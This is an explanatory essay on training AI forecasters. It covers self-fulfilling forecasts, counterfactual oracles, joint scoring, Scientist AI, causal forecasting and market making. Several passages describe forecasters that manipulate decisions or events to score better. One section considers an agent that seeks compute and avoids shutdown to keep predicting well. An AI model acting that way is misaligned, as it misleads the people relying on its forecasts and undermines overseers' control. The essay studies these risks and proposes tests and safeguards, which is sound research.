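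### Why the learning method matters

In the first example, a forecaster learns to report 0% if it is trained by trying different reports, letting each one affect the world, and strengthening those that score best. Another method treats the outcome as given and moves the report towards it. If the report starts at 0%, the event happens 20% of the time, so the report moves to 20%. The event then happens 30% of the time, so the report moves to 30%, then 35%, and eventually 40%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that methods of this type reach fixed points under suitable conditions. If there are several fixed points, the starting report determines which one the method reaches, and the forecaster doesn't choose among them to get a better score.

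Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is about this difference. Its characters argue over whether a prediction machine would manipulate the world, and a mathematician contrasts a machine that adjusts its output to resemble past observations with one that seeks reward by any means. Demski intended none of the characters to be entirely right. A method may also never settle on a forecast. If officials prevent an epidemic whenever one is forecast and relax whenever none is, the forecasts could alternate forever.

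### Forecasts that guide a decision

Boeken and colleagues use a similar epidemic to show how *conditional forecasts* can help. Suppose an outbreak is certain without social distancing and impossible with it, and officials impose distancing whenever the forecast chance of an outbreak is above 50%. Any single forecast will then be wrong, because officials prevent the outbreak if the forecast is above 50% and let it happen otherwise. But a forecaster can correctly predict what would happen under each decision. This works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the officials' decision.

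Robin Hanson introduced the term *decision markets* for markets that collect forecasts for each option to help someone choose, as *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) recounts. Only one option is ever tried, so nobody can score the forecasts for the others.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. One action has a 50% chance of a good result and another has a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the decision-maker picks the better action, and the forecaster's expected log score is −0.69. If the forecaster lies that the better action has only a 20% chance but is honest about the other, the decision-maker picks the worse action, and the expected score rises to −0.56. The score is higher because the worse action's result is more predictable, and the false forecast is never scored because the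 better action isn't taken.

One remedy is to choose partly at random, so that every option has some chance of being tried, and to give more weight to scores for unlikely options. If the decision-maker has a 1% chance of picking an option, the trainer multiplies the score for that option's forecast by 100. The decision-maker must sometimes take an action that looks bad, and few people would honestly commit to taking a disastrous one. The rare, heavily weighted scores also make training noisy. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids random choice by asking for forecasts of a proxy, something related that people can observe whatever they decide, but this only works if a good proxy exists.

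### Scoring only forecasts that nobody reads

An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a design that removes the oracle's reward for influencing people with its answers. In a small, random share of cases, nobody sees the answer, and an automated system scores it once the outcome is known. In all other cases, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads its answer. Because the oracle can earn a reward only when its answer goes unread, it does best by reporting the probability the event would have if nobody read the answer. This design is called a *counterfactual oracle*.

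The drawback is that people get the answer to a slightly different question. Suppose the event in the first example would happen 30% of the time if nobody saw a forecast. The oracle would forecast 30%, but publishing that number would raise the chance to 35%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 60% of the forecast plus 70% of what the profit would otherwise have been. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 when people read a forecast of 6. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, but training did not reward the network for finding it. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on the ones people read.

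This difference is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will prove false because somebody acted on them. If an oracle predicts what would happen without the warning, they can learn what they need to prevent.

The design still needs real outcomes in cases where nobody reads the answer. For example, an oracle can't learn whether a treatment works unless somebody tries the treatment without seeing its forecast. A second oracle can also undo the protection. If people respond to a hidden answer by asking another oracle the same question, the first oracle will start to predict what happens after they read the second oracle's answer.

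Training on past events gives much the same protection without hiding anything. Nobody who took part in a 2024 election could have read a forecast that a model wrote in 2026. Most of the forecasters trained on resolved questions could not influence the events they were scored on. These forecasters may still make the same error as Armstrong and O'Rourke's network once many people read their forecasts, because they were trained on events that their forecasts did not affect. Live training, as in *FutureWorld*, gives this protection only if nobody acts on the forecasts before the questions resolve.

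### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's remedy is to have two or more forecasters answer the same questions and to reward each with its own score minus the average of the others' scores. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the decision-maker towards a predictable action, because all the forecasters' scores rise together.

Suppose Othman and Sandholm's example has a second, honest forecaster, and the decision-maker believes the more favourable forecast for each action. The lie no longer prevents the better action, so the decision-maker takes it and the false 20% forecast is scored against the outcome. The liar's expected log score is −0.92, compared with −0.69 for its honest rival. Hudson proves that forecasters are honest about the best action whenever none of them would gain by changing strategy. Among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike,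 only this subtraction has that effect, so developers are unlikely to get it by accident. Forecasters have a weaker incentive to be honest about actions that are not taken.

The subtraction also works in the first example. Suppose the public sees the average of two forecasts. If one forecaster says 0% and the other says 40%, the event happens 30% of the time, and their expected Brier scores are 0.30 and 0.22. Each does best by saying 40%, whatever the other says. GRPO similarly subtracts the group's average reward. If a trainer published the forecast from one random rollout on a live question and scored the whole group against the outcome, GRPO without its scaling step would also push the forecasts in this example towards 40%.

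Hudson tested joint scoring on small neural networks that forecast eight outcomes for each of eight possible actions. A simulated user chose among the actions, and training deliberately accounted for how the forecasts affected that choice. Networks trained on their own scores became very accurate about whichever action the user took, but their accuracy across all the actions rose early and then fell, and the user's results stopped improving. With joint scoring, both accuracy and the user's results kept improving.

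In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate the user. Training that ignored the networks' influence, as training on past events does, reduced the manipulation. Jointly scoring two different forecasts from the same network reduced it faster and further. These results are encouraging, but they come from a toy environment, and Hudson's proofs assume that all the forecasters have the same information.

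### A predictor with no stake in events

Yoshua Bengio wants to build a predictor that has no preferences about events. He and his colleagues describe it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which argues that an AI agent is dangerous when it combines intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. Their *Scientist AI* would have intelligence, few ways to act, and no goals. One component would propose theories to explain a set of data, and another would combine the theories into a probability for any statement. Only one probability is correct given the data and the starting assumptions, so a perfect version could not choose an answer because of its effects, though a real neural network would only approximate that version.

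*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), from Bengio's research organisation LawZero, sets out rules for training such a system. The data stay fixed throughout training, and nothing in the process, including the choice of which version to keep, may depend on what the predictor's answers cause after release. Most training text is treated as a record that somebody made a claim, so that the predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating their goals.

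For events that a forecast can influence, a separate program queries the predictor for the event's probability after the release of each possible forecast. The program then looks for a forecast that equals the probability predicted after its release. In the first example, it would find 40%. For the bank run, it would find 10%, 60% and 90%, and choose among them by a written rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the least harm. Somebody still has to choose between futures, but the choice no longer depends on the score. The program also withholds any forecast that the predictor predicts would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

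The main safety result is a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up at any level of training loss before training begins, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. The proof is short once C exists, so the argument depends on both numbers being small. Nobody can calculate either in practice.

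Bengio and colleagues illustrate R with a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users. For this to happen, the predictor would have to misclassify 100 dangerous replies to each user as safe, or 10,000 replies in total. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a predictor that fails to recognize one kind of manipulation could make all of them.

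The paper reports no experiments. It suggests testing the claim that dangerous predictors are rare by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses, which could refute the claim but not prove it. The design also calls for training a predictor from scratch instead of starting from a language model, which would be expensive. The guarantee doesn't cover agents that use the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) accordingly treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

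### An agent that only wants to predict well

Shulman's comment was about agents that plan how to predict better, not about passive predictors. Such an agent might run experiments, write programs or choose what to read. Byrnes did not want forecasting well to be an AI's only motive.

Research can correct an agent's errors and reveal more about an event, but it usually leaves some uncertainty that controlling the event can remove. Under the Brier formula, an honest forecast of a toss-up has an expected score of 0.25, while an agent that fixes the result can score a perfect 0. Hudson notes the worst case, that a dead person is much more predictable than a living one. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* raises the same concern about systems that can only answer questions, and an agent with money and internet access would have more direct ways to influence events. It would also have reasons to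 acquire computing power and avoid being switched off, because both would help it score well on future questions.

Joint scoring might not prevent this. An agent that secretly arranges an event knows something its rivals don't, so it can outscore them by forecasting the event confidently.

The reply is that training on resolved questions never rewards control over events. The result of a past election, for example, is the same in every rollout, whatever the agent does. Trying to influence it is wasted effort, so training gives the agent no reason to develop the habit.

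This is right about what the training rewards, but it doesn't show what goal the agent learns. An agent that aims to report what the evidence supports and one that aims only for the best score earn the same rewards on resolved questions. They would behave differently only after release, when the score-seeking agent found an event it could influence. Hudson lists this as one way manipulation could arise even if developers never train for it.

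Developers can also reward a forecaster for influencing outcomes without noticing. If they train many versions on old questions but keep the one that does best on live questions, they favour any version that pushed the results towards its forecasts.

The disagreement depends on which of the two agents training tends to produce, and developers could test this. They could tell a model how its report will affect an event, as in the first example, and how they will score the report. A model that reports what the evidence supports should say 40%, while one that seeks a better score should move towards 0%. They could also place agents in a simulation where they can either research an event or interfere with it. Comparing models before and after forecasting training would show whether the training makes manipulation more common, and repeating the tests on better planners would show whether the problem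 grows with ability. Honest reports would be less reassuring if the model could recognise the test. Hudson's second experiment slightly favours the reply, but its networks were too simple to plan.

In the meantime, a developer could let an agent search a frozen archive but give it no way to send messages, trade or change files outside its workspace. The agent could still plan its research, but it could not question people or run real-world experiments. Giving the agent several motives, as Byrnes prefers, is a weaker safeguard by itself, because the other motives would have to outweigh the gain from controlling outcomes whenever that was easy.

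## From checkable questions to long-range, causal and moral ones

Shulman and Finnveden care most about questions that won't resolve in time to train a model, such as how a technology will change society over thirty years or whether a policy is just. Both hope that reasoning habits shown to work on checkable questions will also work on these.

### Finnveden's ladder

In his Forethought essay on AI for epistemics, Finnveden divides forecasting by how soon the answer is known. Data for forecasting the next day's news are almost unlimited, because one AI can write questions about tomorrow's newspaper, a second can forecast the answers, and a third can read the paper and resolve them.

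For forecasts one month to a year ahead, outcomes are scarcer, but there are enough to compare explicit strategies. Developers could teach a model the strategies that work by putting good examples in its prompt or by fine-tuning it on passages of reasoning that led to accurate forecasts. They could also use constitutional AI to generate more such passages. Beyond a year, Finnveden expects no outcomes to train on, so people will have to give feedback on the reasoning itself, guided by what worked at shorter ranges. Long-range forecasters could also consult shorter-range ones, whose reliability developers would have measured.

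Moving from checkable questions to long-range ones is risky because a habit can work at one range and fail at another. Suppose a government has a 1% chance of falling each month. The rule "expect no change" is right 99% of the time over one month and 89% of the time over a year, but only 3% of the time over thirty years. Estimating the monthly chance and compounding it works at every range, as long as that chance stays the same. A model trained on short-range outcomes could have learned either habit. People need to know which one it uses to judge whether its thirty-year forecasts are reliable, so Finnveden wants people to be able to understand what the model has learned.

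### Testing methods on past discoveries

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman suggests testing a method of reasoning about hard questions by asking whether it could have forecast quantum mechanics, or modern AI, from all the data available in 1900. The evidence then was far from conclusive, as it is for many long-range and philosophical questions today. If the method led to good forecasts of such discoveries, he would have more reason to trust it on questions with no available answer.

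The test needs a capable model that has read nothing written after 1900, but existing models trained only on old text are weak. History also provides few independent cases, because correcting a model's forecasts about quantum mechanics would give it a clue about nuclear weapons.

The choice of cases can also reveal the answers, because people mostly remember the ideas that succeeded. A fair test would include ideas that looked promising in 1900 but failed, such as the ether, which physicists thought carried light waves. Even then, a few dozen cases might identify a bad method but could not show which of several good methods was best.

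### Conditional questions

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as a stock market crash if a particular party wins an election. The blog Astral Codex Ten reported in 2026 on a conversation with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, which had tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, apparently because they did not fully understand the task.

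The researchers expect this ability to improve gradually. They thought AI systems were still worse at it than top superforecasters, but would not guess how the systems compared with an average intelligent person. The systems tested are now old, and the institute is working on a new test.

Conditional questions are also an inefficient source of training data, because a trainer can grade a forecast only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 5% chance, the trainer will be able to grade forecasts on only about 500 of 10,000 questions.

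### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal one

Someone choosing a policy wants to know what the policy would cause, which a conditional forecast may not reveal. In *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, for example, FutureSearch asked Claude Opus 5 for the chance that an event caused mainly by AI would do more than $1 billion in damage. The model answered 62% if the United States legislated a pause on training frontier AI before the end of 2026, and 8% if it did not.

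The model estimated that a disaster would be almost eight times as likely if Congress passed a pause. It put the chance of a pause at only 1.5%, and its written reasoning was that Congress would pass one only after a severe shock, which would also make major damage likely. A policymaker might instead conclude from the estimates that the pause itself would increase the risk.

A pause could have no effect at all and still produce those two forecasts. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 65% in a world with a shock and 5% in a world without one, regardless of what Congress does. Suppose also that a shock occurs in 95% of the worlds with a pause and 5% of the worlds without one. The conditional forecasts are then

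with a pause: 0.95 × 65% + 0.05 × 5% = 62%

without a pause: 0.05 × 65% + 0.95 × 5% = 8%.

If the pause halved the risk in every world, the first figure would fall to 31%, and the pause would still look harmful.

To estimate the effect, a forecaster can consider worlds with and without a shock separately, then weight them by the overall chance of a shock, about 6% here. If the pause has no effect, this gives a 9% chance of disaster with or without the pause. The institute's researchers described a similar approach to Astral Codex Ten, using many more factors. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, too many for people to forecast but feasible for an AI. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out an important common cause, and the blogger knew of no studies of how well it works.

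FutureSearch tries to get causal forecasts by changing its forecaster's instructions. It tells the forecaster to imagine advising one person who will soon make a decision that is hard to reverse, and to forecast the result of each option separately. The company sells this service, and its favourable assessment is based on the forecaster's reasoning. It doesn't report a comparison of the forecasts with outcomes.

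### Changing one thing in a simulated world

Researchers can check causal forecasts directly in a world they can replay. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight. A model reads a report on a game at turn 60, then forecasts what will happen later. To pose a causal question, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing, and let the game continue. They can then score the forecast against what happens in the changed game.

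They tried two changes: making a civilisation a republic and giving it 500 extra gold. All nine models in the main comparison made better forecasts when told about the change, but the average gains were small, between 0.013 and 0.062.

In a separate trial, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 with no condition and 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing, but 0.360 when the civilisation became a republic. Answering 50% every time would have scored better, at 0.25. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model responded to the content of the change and not just to the word "if". The result also shows that a model can forecast well in an ordinary game and still judge the effects of a change poorly. The researchers describe these experiments as demonstrations, not as a full-scale test of causal forecasting.

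A simulator could also provide training data. Lee and colleagues suggest replaying each world many times with different random events and scoring each forecast against how often the predicted outcome occurs. This would remove most of the noise from grading a probability against one outcome, and it would work for causal questions too. But Freeciv has fixed rules and simple computer opponents, so a model might learn about the game without getting better at forecasting what people will do.

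### AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress matter for Finnveden's purposes because he wants good judgement during the development of advanced AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. The blog gives an example from summer 2026, when leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year.

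One such miss is weak evidence of a problem, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. A long list of misses is also weaker evidence than it seems, because one unexpectedly fast period of progress affects many questions at once. If the outcomes of 50 AI questions had a correlation of 0.3 with one another, they would provide only about as much evidence as three independent questions. Some experts therefore attribute the misses to a single correlated mistake, not to a fault in the forecasters' methods.

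Others suspect that the usual forecasting methods work badly for AI. Good forecasters normally start from the base rate in a comparison class and adjust it slightly for the case at hand, which usually works better than reasoning from a big idea. For AI, the big idea that performance improves predictably with more computing power may have been the better guide. This possibility is a serious problem for the ladder, because the tested rules might fail on AI, where developers most want help. A trainer would probably include the use of comparison classes in any such set of rules, since it was among the habits most closely linked to accuracy in the Good Judgment Project.

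Telling an AI forecaster to adopt the views of people who expect rapid progress doesn't fix the problem. The institute's researchers said the forecaster then raises its estimates on all AI questions without working out what those views imply.

### Decades ahead

Researchers have run few direct tests of long-range forecasting because they don't want to wait decades for results. The only encouraging one that Astral Codex Ten mentions is a study of people's 25-year forecasts. Even if its result holds for other subjects, it doesn't show how well AI systems forecast that far ahead.

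Freeciv provides some evidence because hundreds of turns take little time to play. The table shows average Brier scores for the nine models in the main comparison. It also shows the rank correlation, across 30 models, between accuracy on these questions and on ForecastBench's real-world questions about published data.

| Turns ahead | Average Brier score | Correlation with accuracy on real questions |
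|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.205 | 0.63 |
| 150 | 0.287 | 0.17 |
| 210 | 0.264 | 0.48 |

The scores above 0.25, which are worse than always answering 50%, show that the models became overconfident at long range. They were also overconfident when forecasting the size of a civilisation's treasury. At the longest ranges, about half of the actual values fell below the models' 10th percentile forecasts, when only about 10% should have.

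Skill on real questions carried over well to the shortest-range game questions and less reliably to longer-range ones. These results don't test Finnveden's method, because nobody had taught the models habits chosen for medium-range accuracy. A developer could test it in a simulator by selecting habits for their accuracy on questions 30 turns ahead, then checking them on questions 210 turns ahead.

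Some distant questions may also be more predictable than they seem. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* suggests that whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 may depend little on chance. A forecaster who understood AI and economics well enough could perhaps work out the answer, whereas sports leagues deliberately keep their matches uncertain. Good reasoning could then improve forecasts more on the jobs question than on sports, but this wouldn't help anyone recognise good reasoning before 2050.

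Another approach is to find questions that bear on the distant one but resolve sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute had experts build "conditional trees" to generate informative questions about AI risk. As the earlier questions resolve, people can see whether a forecaster revises its long-range forecast sensibly, although sensible revisions don't guarantee an accurate forecast.

### Paying forecasters to predict one another

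Other methods reward a forecaster by comparing its report with someone else's, without waiting for an outcome. The simplest pays two people when their answers match. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen explain in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) that this encourages people to report what everyone already knows and withhold private information.

Suppose two graders each decide whether a newspaper article is misleading. Most articles are fine, so a grader who finds one misleading expects the other to agree only 40% of the time. If she earns money only for matching the other grader, she should call the article fine.

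*Peer prediction* instead uses her answer to forecast the other grader's answer, then scores that forecast. Suppose the organiser knows that a second grader answers "misleading" 40% of the time when the first finds an article misleading, and 10% of the time when the first finds it fine. If she finds an article misleading and says so, the organiser forecasts 40%, and her expected Brier score is 0.24. If she answers "fine", the organiser forecasts 10%, and her expected score is 0.33, which is worse.

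Honesty is therefore her best choice if the other grader is honest and the organiser's figures are right. But if both graders call every article fine, each scores 0.01 every time, more than the average score for honesty. Later versions use answers to many similar questions to lower the score for such empty agreement. The few experiments with these methods have had mixed results.

### Markets that resolve themselves

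Srinivasan and colleagues designed a prediction market for questions that nobody can resolve. Agents arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and report a new one. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few agents receive a flat fee, and the final forecast takes the place of the outcome in everyone else's payment. If the previous forecast was q₀, the agent's is q and the final one is r, the agent earns

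r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

This is Hanson's market scoring rule, except that forecasts are scored against a probability instead of a yes-or-no outcome. An agent who raises the forecast from 50% to 60% earns 0.14 if the final forecast is 90%.

An agent could profit by misleading the final agent. Two forecasts that agree near certainty score better than two that agree near 50%, so agents have a reason to exaggerate if others will follow. Srinivasan and colleagues prevent this by ensuring that enough agents report in between, each with new information. If each agent's private clue points the right way 70% of the time, 45 later clues are enough, by their formula, to keep the effect below one percentage point.

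They prove that honesty is then each agent's best choice if all the others are honest. The proof assumes that the agents are rational, start from the same beliefs, and have clues that are independent of one another given the truth. If all the agents instead repeated the same number, they would earn nothing because none would improve the forecast. The paper has no experimental test.

Copies of one AI model are unlikely to have independent clues, because they learned from the same text and tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose they all put the chance of an event at 90% when the evidence supports 60%. A better-informed agent changes the forecast to 60%, but the others ignore it and move back to 90%. The better-informed agent loses 0.23 in the self-resolving market, which trains it to share the error. If the market had rewarded forecasts according to real outcomes, the agent would have gained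 0.31 on average.

Peer prediction fails in the same way. If both graders mistake satire for deception, they will predict each other's answers well and earn good scores. Using graders from different developers might help if their training data and methods differ. Researchers could measure the problem by running a self-resolving market on questions with known answers and comparing its final forecasts with those answers.

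### Predicting what a judge will believe

*AI safety via market making* (Evan Hubinger, 2020) proposes training a model, the predictor, to forecast what a human judge will think after hearing all the relevant arguments. The predictor first forecasts the judge's final belief. A second model, the adversary, then writes an argument to move the judge as far as possible from that forecast. The predictor reads the argument and forecasts again, and the cycle continues until its forecasts stop changing.

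Training rewards the predictor for matching the judge's final belief and the adversary for changing the predictor's forecast. If the predictor forecasts 60% and an argument would bring the judge down to 30%, the adversary earns a reward for finding it. The predictor should eventually learn to forecast 30% before the adversary makes the argument. Developers then use the predictor and discard the adversary.

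The method gives true answers only if the arguments leave the judge believing the truth. Hubinger accepts that false arguments might be more convincing than true ones, in which case a model that accurately predicts the judge's belief would report a false one. This is a practical concern because GPT-4.5 persuaded students of wrong answers about as often as right ones in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. Hubinger's partial remedy is to let the adversary question and inspect the version of itself that wrote an earlier argument, so that it can earn a reward by exposing a lie.

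Both models must also optimize only for reward at the current step. An adversary that planned ahead could release its information in small pieces to collect more reward. Since the predictor's answer can affect what the judge later believes, a predictor that planned ahead might choose answers that made the judge easier to predict.

A commenter on the post found another way errors could go undetected. Hubinger had suggested letting arguments cite the predictor's own answers, so that a judge who can add only two numbers at a time could check the sum of a long list. But the predictor might support "8 − 5 = 2" by citing its answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and support that by citing "8 − 5 = 2". The judge would find each step valid and miss the mistake. Hubinger replied that another argument could expose the error, and the commenter agreed that this might usually happen in practice.

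The idea has had little testing. In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes had open models play the roles but did not implement the training. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) adapts the approach to groups of language models that trade on a shared probability.

### Moral and philosophical questions

Shulman would also apply the tested rules to philosophy and morals. He argues in the 80,000 Hours interview that reasoning by rules that work everywhere else would probably be far better than how people naturally approach these subjects. He expects the results to challenge every political, philosophical and religious system, since none is likely to be right about everything.

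The first objection is that nobody can check the results. A proper score can grade a 70% forecast because the event either happens or doesn't, but no event shows whether 70% was a good probability for the claim that eating meat is wrong. If there are no moral facts, the probability has nothing to match, and even if there are, nobody has a set of moral questions with known answers on which to test the rules.

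Agreement between models can't fill this gap. Models trained by developers on the political left and right might agree about facts because both have to predict the same world, but they could agree about morals because they were trained on similar texts or because their developers rewarded similar opinions. Methods that score forecasters on how well they predict one another would reward that agreement whether or not the shared view was right.

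Rules chosen for factual accuracy may also be wrong for value judgements. Looking up how often similar events have happened helps to predict a war, but there is no record of how often similar acts have been morally wrong. Giving weight to expert consensus usually makes forecasts more accurate, but in a society whose scholars defended slavery, it would have led a person to wrongly conclude that slavery was acceptable.

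Other rules seem to carry over better. Asking whether a judgement would stay the same if the parties changed places tests for favouritism in both moral and factual questions. However, a person can apply a bad principle consistently, so the rule can expose some errors but can't establish that a principle is sound.

Shulman replies that moral disputes often contain factual claims, many of them false. Defenders of the divine right of kings claimed that God had given monarchs their authority. Opponents of women's entry into professions argued that women did not want to enter them, which would have made bans pointless if true. They also predicted that society would suffer if the bans ended. An honest forecaster could have tested that prediction without taking a position on equality.

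He adds that people have liked how better knowledge and reasoning changed their societies' values in the past. This is weak evidence that the changes were right, because people who grow up with a set of values tend to approve of them. The point about false factual claims doesn't depend on this historical claim.

Finnveden's Forethought essay gives other ways better forecasting could help. It could show people the realistic consequences of a moral principle, or warn them that a method of deliberation is likely to go wrong. It could also reveal the factual causes of a moral disagreement, so people could decide which intuitions to trust. In each case, people still make the value judgement themselves.

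The more a dispute is about facts, the more this would help to settle it. Some supporters of the death penalty would change their minds if they learned that it didn't deter murder, while others think murderers deserve to die whatever the effect on crime. Researchers could estimate how much of a dispute is about facts by asking people in advance what they would conclude if each disputed claim turned out to be true, and what they would conclude if it turned out to be false.
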